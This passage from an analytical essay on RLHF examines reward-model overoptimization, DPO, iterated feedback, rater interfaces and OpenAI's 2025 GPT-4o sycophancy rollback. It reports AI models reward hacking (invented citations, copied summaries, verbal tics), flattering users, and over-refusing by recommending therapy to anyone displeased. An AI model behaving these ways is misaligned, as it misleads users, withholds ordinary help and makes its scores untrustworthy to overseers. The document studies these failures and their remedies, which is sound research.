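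π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. In other words, the ideal policy takes each output's starting probability and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. For any two outputs Z(x) cancels, which leaves

π(A|x) / π(B|x) = [ρ(A|x) / ρ(B|x)] · exp((r(x, A) − r(x, B))/β)

The pair that raters split 75 to 25 has a gap of ln 3. If the starting model is equally likely to write either output, the trained model's odds of writing A rather than B are 3^(1/β) to 1. With β = 1, the odds are 3 to 1, the same as among the raters. With β = 0.1, they are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, to 1, so the trained model almost never writes B, even though a quarter of the raters preferred it.

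Designers often want this. If A is correct and the dissenting raters made a mistake, the model should give A every time. Rafailov and colleagues similarly argue that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not repeat it in half its answers. But a gap of ln 3 is the same whether the dissenters were careless or had a different need, so training suppresses their choice either way.

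*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that with no penalty, a 51% majority is enough for the best policy to give the majority's answer every time. With β = 0.1, the odds would be only about 1.5 to 1. The paper also shows that a perfect reward model would not solve the problem, because the starting model already favors some answers over others. If it writes B 99 times as often as A, then even at β = 1 the trained model still writes B 33 times as often, although three raters in four prefer A.

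These odds describe the ideal solution, which real training usually doesn't reach. The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the rewards. But the formula still shows which way training pushes and how hard.

### No person answers during training

This stage provides the best case for calling human feedback another verification oracle. Once fitted, a reward model applies a fixed standard that its own scores cannot change. The people whose choices shaped that standard may have brought a great deal of unwritten intent to those choices, but they do not score the outputs during training. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of small research runs in which a network scored all 307,200 outputs per run (600 steps, 64 prompts per step and eight outputs per prompt).

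This stage does badly on the four tests. The reward model scores text without access to the user's need or circumstances. If the policy finds an absurd output with a high score, training makes that output more common and leaves the standard unchanged. The policy's high score is also weak evidence of quality, because training selected the policy for that score. In one respect the reward model is a worse oracle than the verifier that approved the empty list, because that verifier never made a mistake about its own specification.

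For outputs like those the raters saw, I think a defender of RLHF could fairly reply that people did answer, only in advance. A teacher who writes a marking scheme is still judging the essays when an assistant applies it. But raters usually compare outputs from the starting model or an early version of the policy, and training is meant to change what the model writes. The FDA asks manufacturers to validate on representative product for much the same reason. The comparisons may have been excellent evidence about the earlier model, but how much of that evidence still applies to the trained model is an empirical question.

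### How a rising score can hide falling quality

An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows what can go wrong. A starting model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a fair one 49% and a flawed one 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, such as an impressive but invented citation. The flawed answer scores 1 on this feature and the others score 0. (The citation and its score are this report's additions.) The rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The table applies the formula for the ideal policy.

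| Policy | Good | Fair | Flawed | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Moderate training helps because the reward model scores the two common answers correctly. Further training shifts the output toward the rare answer, which the reward model scores too highly. The reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would not notice the problem. A test on ordinary outputs would not reveal much either, because the flawed answer rarely appears in them.

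This is overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human labelers. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimized against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

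They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n outputs and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·log d)

The number a reflects how much early optimization helps, and b reflects how quickly further optimization erodes the gain. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). After the peak, the gold-standard score falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

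Larger proxies and more comparisons helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger policy started out better but peaked at about the same distance from its starting point. Random errors in the proxy are not enough to explain why quality falls. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score would be real, and quality would never drop. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

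The gold standard in this study was itself a model, so the study measures the gap between a scorer and the labels it was trained on, but not the gap between those labels and what anyone intended. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. The copied summaries and the hedging about pumpkins in OpenAI's earlier experiments came largely from the second gap, and the scorer may have learned the labels quite accurately in those cases.

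### What newer experiments found

Studies from 2026 confirm that score and quality diverge, but their findings differ on how severe the outcome is. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, instead of a learned reward model. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of training and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. The divergence therefore occurs even when the scorer has not been fitted to comparisons.

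In experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues, quality levelled off instead of falling. They trained policies with about one or two billion parameters against reward models of similar size, and used two larger reward models as the gold standard. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score. They attributed the plateau to the KL penalty.

The policies learned different behavior depending on which reward model they trained against. Wang, Du and colleagues built one reward model on a Qwen base model and another on a Llama base model. Both learned from the same pool of comparisons, though the Llama version needed more of them, and both predicted held-out comparisons with 79.8% accuracy. The researchers then asked the trained policies about 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that do not exist. Policies trained against the Qwen reward model invented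 details 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 83% and 95% before training. Policies trained against the Llama reward model mostly stopped inventing details, but they also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead.

This may be the recent result that bears most on the question of intent. Two scorers that seemed to fit one set of judgments equally well produced nearly opposite habits in training, and it is hard to believe that the judgments supported both. Some of the standard came from the base model and the fitting process, which the raters did not control. However, the models were small by current standards. The labels also came from the gold models, so this experiment, too, does not measure how well human labels match intent.

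### Staying close to the starting model

If the scorer's errors come from unfamiliar outputs, an obvious remedy is to penalize the policy for moving away from the starting model. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty (β = 0.001), the policies of Wang, Du and colleagues lost 0.067 standard deviations of gold score after their peak, compared with at most 0.007 at β = 0.01 and 0.05. That supports the remedy, but the penalty does not improve the scorer. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping early, since quality at a given distance from the starting model was the same with or without it.

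How far is it safe to go? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an answer from a simplified model in which each output's quality is an independent draw from a bell curve. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

M comparisons can support a policy only up to a budget of about log M, less an allowance for comparisons irrelevant to the prompt. Because the limit is logarithmic, a hundred times as many comparisons justify a budget only 4.6 units larger. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain closely followed the predicted dependence on M, even after noise had changed a third of the labels. The annotator was again a model, with 70 billion parameters, and Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences to future work.

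They found each peak by checking the gold score. A developer has no gold model, so someone has to judge the policy's new outputs by a standard other than the reward to learn where quality starts to fall. A KL limit can reduce the need for validation but cannot replace it, and it holds the policy back from improvements as well as from errors.

### Using several scorers

Another remedy is to fit several reward models and distrust outputs on which they disagree. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this remedy in *Helping or Herding?*, using human preference data for two of their three tasks. For each task and model size, they fitted 25 reward models that differed only in their random starting conditions. The 25 had almost identical accuracy on held-out comparisons, but when two models whose starting conditions differed from pretraining onward each picked the best of 16 outputs, they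 disagreed more than half the time.

Such disagreement is useful, since it flags outputs that the comparisons don't settle. Hahami and colleagues derive a rule for using it. If r is the score from one member of the ensemble, the cautious combined reward is

−β · log(average of exp(−r/β))

Suppose eight of ten scorers give an output 1 and two give it −1. The plain average is 0.6 and the worst score is −1. At β = 0.5 the rule gives −0.23, so the two low scores outweigh the eight high ones. A larger β moves the result towards the average, and a smaller β moves it towards the worst score. Hahami and colleagues stress that the rule helps only if disagreement between scorers reflects real uncertainty.

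In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles of reward models beat single ones, especially when the members were pretrained separately. The ensembles still failed wherever their members shared an error. Policies trained for factual summaries made them too short, those trained for summary quality made them too long, and assistants overused stock formats. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same problem with an ensemble of models judging school mathematics, where the right answers are known. Late in training, the ensemble's reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

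Ensembles therefore address the part of the problem that Gao and colleagues measured. But if most raters prefer a confident tone to a correct answer, every model in the ensemble will learn to score the confident tone higher, and their agreement will look like certainty.

### Treating the reward as evidence

A more ambitious reply drops the assumption that the reward defines success. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its reward function, which the designer wrote with particular situations in mind, as evidence about what the designer wants.

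"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward function works on test maps with dirt and grass, but the robot then meets lava, which she never considered. If the robot takes the reward literally, it has no reason to avoid the lava and drives in. With inverse reward design, it considers many reward functions that the designer might have had in mind, and gives more weight to those that would score its behaviour on the test maps highly. A function that penalizes lava fits as well as one that ignores it, because the test maps had no lava. The robot cannot tell which is right, so it goes around the lava if it plans cautiously. In simulated grid worlds, robots that reasoned this way did much better than robots that took the reward literally.

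In RLHF, this would mean trusting the reward model on the kinds of output raters compared and doubting it elsewhere. The reward model would then no longer be a full verification oracle, because a high score would not settle whether an output was acceptable. Of the three remedies, I find this one the most promising in principle, because only it represents the difference between what people approved and what they wanted.

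The method requires a set of possible intentions that includes the right one. This is manageable with four types of terrain, but nobody has such a list for everything a person might want from a piece of text. The method also makes the robot avoid lava without finding out whether lava is dangerous. A language model that avoided every unfamiliar kind of output would similarly end up close to its starting model, much as it does under a KL penalty. It would have to ask a person to learn which unfamiliar outputs are good.

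### Training without a reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, starts from the formula for the ideal policy and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward Z(x) term cancels. Substituting the rest into the reward-model loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

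loss = −log σ(β · log(π(y_w|x) / ρ(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x) / ρ(y_l|x)))

Training on this loss makes the winning output more likely and the losing one less likely, relative to the starting model. The policy also serves as its own reward model, hence the paper's subtitle.

Part of the argument does not apply to DPO, because the policy no longer searches for outputs that get high scores, so there is no oracle to query. But DPO adds no contact with people. In the basic version, people finish a fixed set of comparisons before training begins, and neither a person nor a network judges what the policy writes during training. The target is also unchanged. For the pair that raters split 75 to 25, DPO with β = 0.1 aims at the same odds of 59,049 to 1.

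The evidence supports this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard, and found that quality rose and then fell along the curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning. Correcting for output length did not prevent the decline. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the decline can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

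### Where comparisons are still in use

Human comparisons are now one signal among several. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists human annotators, experts, feedback from AI models and automatic checks of the task as possible sources of preference labels. WildReward uses what users say in ordinary chatbot conversations, which is still human feedback but involves no paid rater and no pair of outputs.

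Three series of openly released models, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, give a partial view of current practice. Wang, Du and colleagues examined them at successive stages of training. Each was trained with DPO and then, in the final stage, with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, with no reward model. Structured formatting, the habit that most inflated scores under the researchers' Qwen reward model, became 24, 23 and 15 percentage points more common during DPO and then stayed level. So preferences still had a visible effect on how these models write, even though the final stage used a different signal.

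The preference labels in a DPO stage can come from an AI model instead of people. Outsiders can rarely check which was used, because developers publish little about their preference data. For the largest commercial models, it is even harder to establish what share of the reward comes from human comparisons. The final stage of the three open series is easier to classify because it uses a program that checks answers, and such a program is clearly a verification oracle.

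## Whether fresh comparisons reopen the standard

A reward model stays fixed until developers refit it, which they can do by asking raters to compare the newest policy's outputs and including those choices in the data. If the policy has learned to cite impressive articles that don't exist, raters who notice will reject those answers, and the next reward model will score them lower. This is the best reply to the claim that human feedback is one more fixed checker, because people then judge the model that training produced as well as the one it started from.

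The reply works against some faults. It is less clear that it works when the designers have asked raters the wrong question.

### Offline, batched and continuous collection

In offline collection, raters finish their work before reinforcement learning begins, and developers fit the reward model only once.

In batched collection, raters compare a new batch of the policy's outputs after each round of training against a frozen reward model. Developers then refit the reward model, often on all the comparisons so far, and train the policy again.

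Continuous collection runs everything at once. Ziegler and colleagues built a system of this kind in which raters judged the current policy's outputs while it trained. With N₀ labels at the start and N in total, the number due after a fraction f of training was

N₀ + (N − N₀) · (1 − (1 − f)²)

so three-quarters of the remaining labels were due by the halfway point. If raters fell behind this schedule, the system paused training until they caught up. The researchers refitted the reward model 19 times during a run. Each time they started again from the original language model and made one pass through all the labels collected so far.

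Developers often call both the batched and the continuous versions "online". They also use "on-policy" loosely. Strictly, the term means that the data come from the policy being trained, but according to Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), on-policy preference data can come from any model in the current family. Comparisons that developers call fresh may therefore use outputs from a model closely related to the policy.

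### What fresh comparisons repair

Early work on games and simulated robots already showed the need for fresh comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on comparisons between video clips one or two seconds long. The agents did poorly when all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on endlessly. The labels in this test came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. The standard and the labels were therefore correct, but the reward model had learned only part of the standard from the early clips. More comparisons of later play can fix this kind of fault.

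Ziegler and colleagues compared continuous with offline label collection for language models, using 60,000 labels for each summarization model. Raters preferred the continuously trained model's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for what seems to be the same Reddit comparison and does not explain the difference.) The offline model's summaries were also often inaccurate. For the two style tasks, with 5,000 labels per model, the collection method made almost no difference. Raters split 50–50 on cheerful continuations and 52–48 in favour of continuous collection on descriptive continuations. The researchers suggest that style may take very little data to learn.

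The summarization result is only modest evidence, because training runs vary a lot and repeating them with human raters is expensive. In the same evaluations, the Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 for only 40% of posts, which is hard to explain except as noise.

A bigger problem for the reply is that the winning models were the ones that copied whole sentences from their sources. Raters judged up-to-date outputs throughout training, but the models still learned to copy because raters liked the results. Refitting the reward model to those choices could only reinforce the copying.

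Ziegler and colleagues partly blame continuous collection for their failure to catch the copying, because it made quality control harder. By the time the labeling company identified a poor rater, some of that rater's answers might already have trained the reward model. The company tested raters by mixing in questions with known answers, but those questions used outputs from the original model, which looked less and less like the policy's outputs as the policy changed. A bug in data collection, reward modeling or policy training would also break the whole run, and the researchers found it hard to work on one part at a time. They concluded that batches were the right compromise and planned to use them in future. Apart from the engineering benefits, batches leave time for somebody to read the outputs between rounds.

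Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tried something similar on a larger scale in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). About once a week for five weeks, they updated the models that their crowdworkers talked to. They kept several versions in use at once because RLHF tends to make a model's outputs less varied. To check that the benefit did not come just from having more data, they trained two policies on about 44,000 comparisons each. One set came entirely from an early model. The other drew equally on the early model, a system that wrote several answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest, and the weekly RLHF models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The test doesn't separate the effect of the weekly models from that of the best-of-several system, but it suggests that comparisons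 between better outputs are more useful. Even so, crowdworkers' ratings of the weekly models did not match the reward model's predictions.

### Repeated rounds since 2025

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether overoptimization disappears when developers repeat RLHF with new comparisons. The experiments ran four rounds on a small language model, with a larger reward model in place of human raters. After one round, a policy that moved far enough from its starting point received a negative score from the larger model. After four rounds, policies at the same distance still had positive scores. Keeping all the comparisons from earlier rounds worked best, as did restarting the policy from the original model each round. Policies trained from a badly overoptimized predecessor mostly failed to recover. The gains flattened after three rounds,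 and a little overoptimization remained with every method.

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) also found that three rounds of collection beat offline training, again with a model supplying the labels. Simulated raters make such experiments affordable, but they also guarantee that the standard doesn't change between rounds.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from human raters. It describes 15 successive versions of a Meta model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model from September 2024 predicted 60.8% of annotators' choices in that month's live conversations, but only 50.0% to 51.3% in three later batches, where guessing would get 50%. A reward model retrained on data up to December predicted 66.9% of choices in the December batch and did no worse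 on the September one. New prompts or features, rather than the policy, may explain some of the change between batches. Still, a developer who had kept the September reward model would soon have been training against one that predicted annotators' choices little better than guessing.

Regular retraining did not prevent overoptimization within a round. The reward model scored version 12's responses higher than its predecessor's on 70.7% of user prompts, but a measure of chat use fell by 2.9% in a live test. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

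Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested retraining more directly, in clinical counseling and creative writing. Retraining a reward model on the bad habits an earlier policy had picked up did not prevent reward hacking. A language model had identified those habits, so the experiment doesn't quite test fresh human choices. But the result fits the simulations, which suggest that repeated rounds shrink the gap between reward model and rater without closing it.

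### Three loops

Much of the disagreement about fresh comparisons comes from treating three loops as one.

| Loop | What changes | What stays fixed | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy loop: the policy trains against the reward model | The policy | The reward model | Outputs that the reward model scores low |
| Reward-model loop: developers refit the reward model to new comparisons | The reward model | The question, the instructions and what raters see | High scores for outputs that raters would reject |
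| Instruction loop: designers check the results against what they want | The question, the instructions and what raters see | Nothing in the pipeline | A standard that raters apply correctly but designers do not want |

Fresh comparisons are part of the reward-model loop. They can correct the endless Pong rallies, because the labeler would have marked those down, but not the copied summaries, because the raters approved of them.

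Refitting a reward model after a bad result is like recalibrating a scale, because it brings the checker closer to a standard that developers are holding fixed. Suppose the maker of the three-pound medical device finds that its scale reads half a pound light. It recalibrates the scale and rejects some units it would have passed before. The weight requirement hasn't changed, and nobody has found out that the device blocks the oxygen mask. A defender could object that the reward model is the specification as far as the policy is concerned, so refitting it changes the specification and the reward-model loop passes the test of revision. This is a fair use of "specification", but the standard that the reward model is fitted to stays the same. Under the old American definition, validation means checking whether that standard conforms with people's needs, and a finding that it doesn't can change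 the standard only through the instruction loop.

The same division appears in the formal theory. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version of online RLHF in which each round involves sampling two answers from the current policy, querying a "preference oracle", adding the result to the data, and updating the reward model and the policy. The data, reward model and policy all have a round number, but the oracle doesn't.

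At one stage, many of the policies that Bai and colleagues trained responded to anything remotely sensitive with the same exaggerated caution, recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. The researchers considered collecting more comparisons about harmlessness but doubted that this would help, because the problem came from their instructions to crowdworkers. Crowdworkers were asked to provoke harmful answers and pick the more harmful of two, and each conversation then continued from that answer. From these comparisons, the model could learn what to avoid but very little about how to handle a harmful request well. A flat refusal already counted as about the least harmful answer possible, but the researchers wanted a model that would explain its objection and perhaps talk the user out of the plan.

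The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response in future. That is a change to the specification, and it came from researchers examining what the policy was doing and why. Fresh answers to the old question would probably not have led to it.

### When a rater's choice surprises the designers

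A better objection is that raters may care about things their instructions leave out. If the policy begins to invent citations and the instructions don't mention citations, raters may reject the invented ones anyway. The reward model then learns this preference, and the next policy stops inventing them. In that case, an unwritten requirement has entered training through the reward-model loop alone.

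Fresh comparisons have an advantage over offline collection because new outputs can reveal parts of a person's standard that the old outputs did not, just as the choice between 1, 2 and an empty list revealed the sorting programmer's forgotten rule. When this happens, the standard that governs training expands, even though the document stays the same.

However, raters have to notice the fault. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work, although the researchers had told them to reward only helpful and honest answers. A dead link is one of the easiest falsehoods to check, so invented citations might well have survived many rounds of fresh comparisons.

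Some faults are also invisible in a single comparison. When Baldo and colleagues trained a story-writing model against a reward model with no other safeguards, almost every story it wrote ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The share of its counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. A rater who reads one such story or reply has no reason to object. Anyone who reads fifty in a row will see the problem, but the usual comparison doesn't involve reading that many.

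Designers who want raters only to extend their own judgment, in Coyne's sense, can overrule a rater's surprising choice, but designers who treat it as evidence first have to find it. Suppose raters agree with the designers on 77% of pairs, the rate OpenAI reported for its summarization project. A batch of 1,000 comparisons then contains 230 choices the designers would not have made. If ten of these reflect a missing requirement, they look just like the other 220, because raters don't record their reasons.

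Software could do some of the searching. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a language model a written principle, along with comparisons where the principle agrees with annotators and comparisons where it disagrees. The prompt asks the model to add conditions or exceptions that resolve the disagreements without losing the agreements. Given the rule about referring medical questions to a doctor, and several comparisons in which raters preferred the short answer about a bruise, the model might propose an exception for minor complaints. The objection depends on a process much like this, which turns surprising choices into a proposed change to the specification.

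But the prompt treats the annotators' choices as correct, so a mistake they share would also become a principle. Comparisons from crowdworkers who liked dead links might yield a rule favouring answers with links. A designer could at least read that rule and reject it, which is much harder to do with a preference hidden in a reward model. Someone still has to decide, as part of the instruction loop, whether a surprising choice reveals a missing requirement or is a mistake.

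### Raters who cannot stop the run

An accident at OpenAI shows how little a comparison can express. A bug reversed the reward for a model being trained to write cheerful stories, and the model ended up writing only sexually explicit text. The text stayed fluent because the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

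As a remedy, Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any labeler halt a training run, just as a Toyota factory worker who sees a defect can pull an "Andon cord" to stop the production line. This could have worked only if labelers were seeing the outputs during the run.

The labeling system gave raters no way to report that something had gone badly wrong. It showed each rater a prompt with four continuations and accepted only a number from 0 to 3. The instructions told raters never to choose explicit text, but there was no option to reject all four continuations. Careful answers would not have helped either, because the reward's sign was reversed and a more accurate reward model would only have steered the policy more accurately toward text that raters hated.

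Asking labelers for scores instead of comparisons would probably have exposed a collapse into explicit text, since a long run of ones out of ten is hard to miss, but a gradual decline could still have gone unnoticed. An earlier version of the project asked for ratings from 1 to 10, and the ratings drifted during training as labelers adjusted to whatever the policy was currently writing.

In this case the specification was sound. The raters' instructions were clear and the model was violating them, so an Andon cord would have caught a failure of verification. But a rater who thinks the instructions are wrong faces the same obstacle, because the form has no place to say so.

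### How objections reach the designers

Some labeling forms let people do more than choose between two options. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as impossible to compare, and excluded those pairs. This keeps meaningless answers out of the reward model's training data, but those pairs may be the ones for which the question makes no sense, so it would be worth finding out why people could not answer.

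In one task, Meta's annotators also tagged responses that broke a character's description, and they wrote a better response if both options failed. This made up for the lack of a "none of these" option. Nie and colleagues credit this annotation process for the fall in the share of responses that violated instructions, from 26.6% to 5.8% over six updates. But annotators can use such a tag only to mark that a response broke a rule, not to object to the rule itself.

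Raters could convey that message in free text. Ziegler and colleagues propose asking them to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to suggest a correction, instead of choosing between summaries. Quality control should then be easier, because two people who disagree about which fault matters most may still agree that each has found a real one. Free text could also help with validation. From a comment such as "this just repeats the first paragraph", the designers would have learned about copying in a way they could not from any choice between summaries. Ziegler and colleagues did not test the idea, and the experiments on swapped choices are a reason for caution, since people can readily justify a preference they never had. However, a description of a visible fault is easier to check than an explanation of a choice.

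Raters can also contact the researchers directly. Anthropic invited its regular crowdworkers to a Slack channel and corresponded with them by email so that they could report problems. In the one example Bai and colleagues give, workers reported that some models responded slowly, which cost them money, and the researchers raised their pay. The channel evidently worked, but this report changed the workers' pay and not the standard. Some of OpenAI's revisions to the InstructGPT instructions may well have begun with a question in the raters' chat room. Published accounts contain few details of such exchanges, so the lack of reported examples is only weak evidence that raters' objections have no effect.

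The better-documented changes began with people examining outputs. Bai and colleagues planned a new question after seeing their policies recommend therapy to everyone. Nie and colleagues rewrote their annotation guidelines after version 12 began to overuse emojis, a problem they discovered from emoji counts and a fall in use of the model. They also changed the questions they asked annotators when user feedback or model failures suggested new ones. In these cases the instruction loop did operate, but the comparisons did not trigger it.

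Baldo and colleagues automate part of this work. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's outputs along with their scores, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and writes a penalty for any it finds. A second model then applies the penalties to every output. In the counseling task, the language model wrote 20 penalties, and the policy scored 3.80 on an outside benchmark, compared with 3.37 when trained on the reward model alone. The procedure meets the test of revision because its written standard changes in response to bad results. But no person approves the penalties, so the language model's idea of what is undesirable stands in for the designers'.

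Designers who do revise their instructions are left with comparisons made under the old ones. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping every comparison from earlier rounds, which is safe when the standard doesn't change. Nie and colleagues think their old and new batches worked well together because they had deliberately kept the guidelines as constant as they could. A team that discovers a missing requirement has to relabel its earlier comparisons, discard them, or train on a mixture of two standards, and each new batch collected under the old instructions adds to the comparisons it has to deal with.

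## Whether raters' approval predicts fitness for use

A team that relabels its old comparisons under better instructions will have a consistent set of raters' opinions, but it still won't know whether the outputs raters prefer help the people who use them, which is what validation is meant to establish. That is why Ziegler and colleagues called it perilous to rely on win rates from labelers at the company that had supplied their training data. They added that the models had an incentive to exploit quirks of the labeling process, and they printed samples of the models' writing so that readers could judge for themselves.

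A high win rate could be misleading if the raters have unusual tastes, which a developer can check by hiring other raters. It could also be misleading if the answers please almost everyone who reads them but still serve users badly. Asking more readers which answer they prefer won't reveal this second problem.

### Raters who supplied no training data

Ouyang and colleagues used their unscreened labelers, who had supplied no training data, to check whether the results reflected tastes peculiar to the original raters. The unscreened labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the original raters did. The team also divided the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the held-out group, compared with 72.4% of those made by the groups used for training.

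So InstructGPT had not just learned the habits of 40 contractors. The comparisons also improved more than style. On tasks where the answer should come only from a text in the prompt, labelers found that InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the model improved on real people's requests.

However, the new labelers read the same kind of prompt on the same kind of screen and answered the same question as the old ones, so they would have shared any error that came from not knowing how a customer used the output. The researchers did not ask the customers whether the outputs had worked.

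### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows what can happen when developers do ask users. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29 and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2.

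OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals covering, among other things, whether answers are correct, safe, liked by users and consistent with the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. Neither account gives the weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs data.

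The model went through several checks before and after its release.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | What it found | Verification or validation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Test sets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results | Verification, with no test for sycophancy |
| A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small number of users | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model | Validation in its conditions, but with approval standing in for the need |
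| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff who knew the Model Spec well | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off | Validation against the designers' intent, outside ordinary use |
| Monitoring after release | Early use, user feedback and internal signals | A clear problem within two days | Validation |

The expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were reason enough to hold back a model with good test results. It released the model because the users who had tried it responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

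Part of the failure was in verification. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but none of OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations tested for it. A sycophancy test might have stopped the release without anyone learning anything new about what users need.

The A/B tests failed for a different reason. They used the right people in the right conditions, which tests with paid raters almost never do, but they measured success partly by the same thumbs ratings that the update had started to train on. If users press thumbs-up for agreement, training on those ratings makes the model more agreeable, and the A/B test then records more thumbs-up. This would happen even if none of the test users had contributed to the training data, because they would tend to make the same errors as those who had. Ziegler and colleagues' warning about using the same raters therefore applies equally to new people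 who share the old raters' bias.

The expert testers were more independent, because the model had not trained on their impressions, and they came closest to finding the problem before release. OpenAI afterward committed to blocking launches over behavior problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process, planned a trial phase for volunteers and gave hands-on testing more weight. These commitments changed the requirements for releasing a model, so the episode passed the test of revision, but only after the update had reached the public.

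### What flattering answers do to the people who like them

Researchers had linked human feedback to sycophancy well before this episode. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 paper with the same lead author, which found that language models tend to give answers users rate favorably rather than accurate ones. The 2023 paper mostly concerned factual questions, whose answers a reader can in principle look up. Newer experiments study personal advice, where approval is harder to check and the consequences come later.

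Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the poster had asked whether they were in the wrong and the community had judged that they were. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

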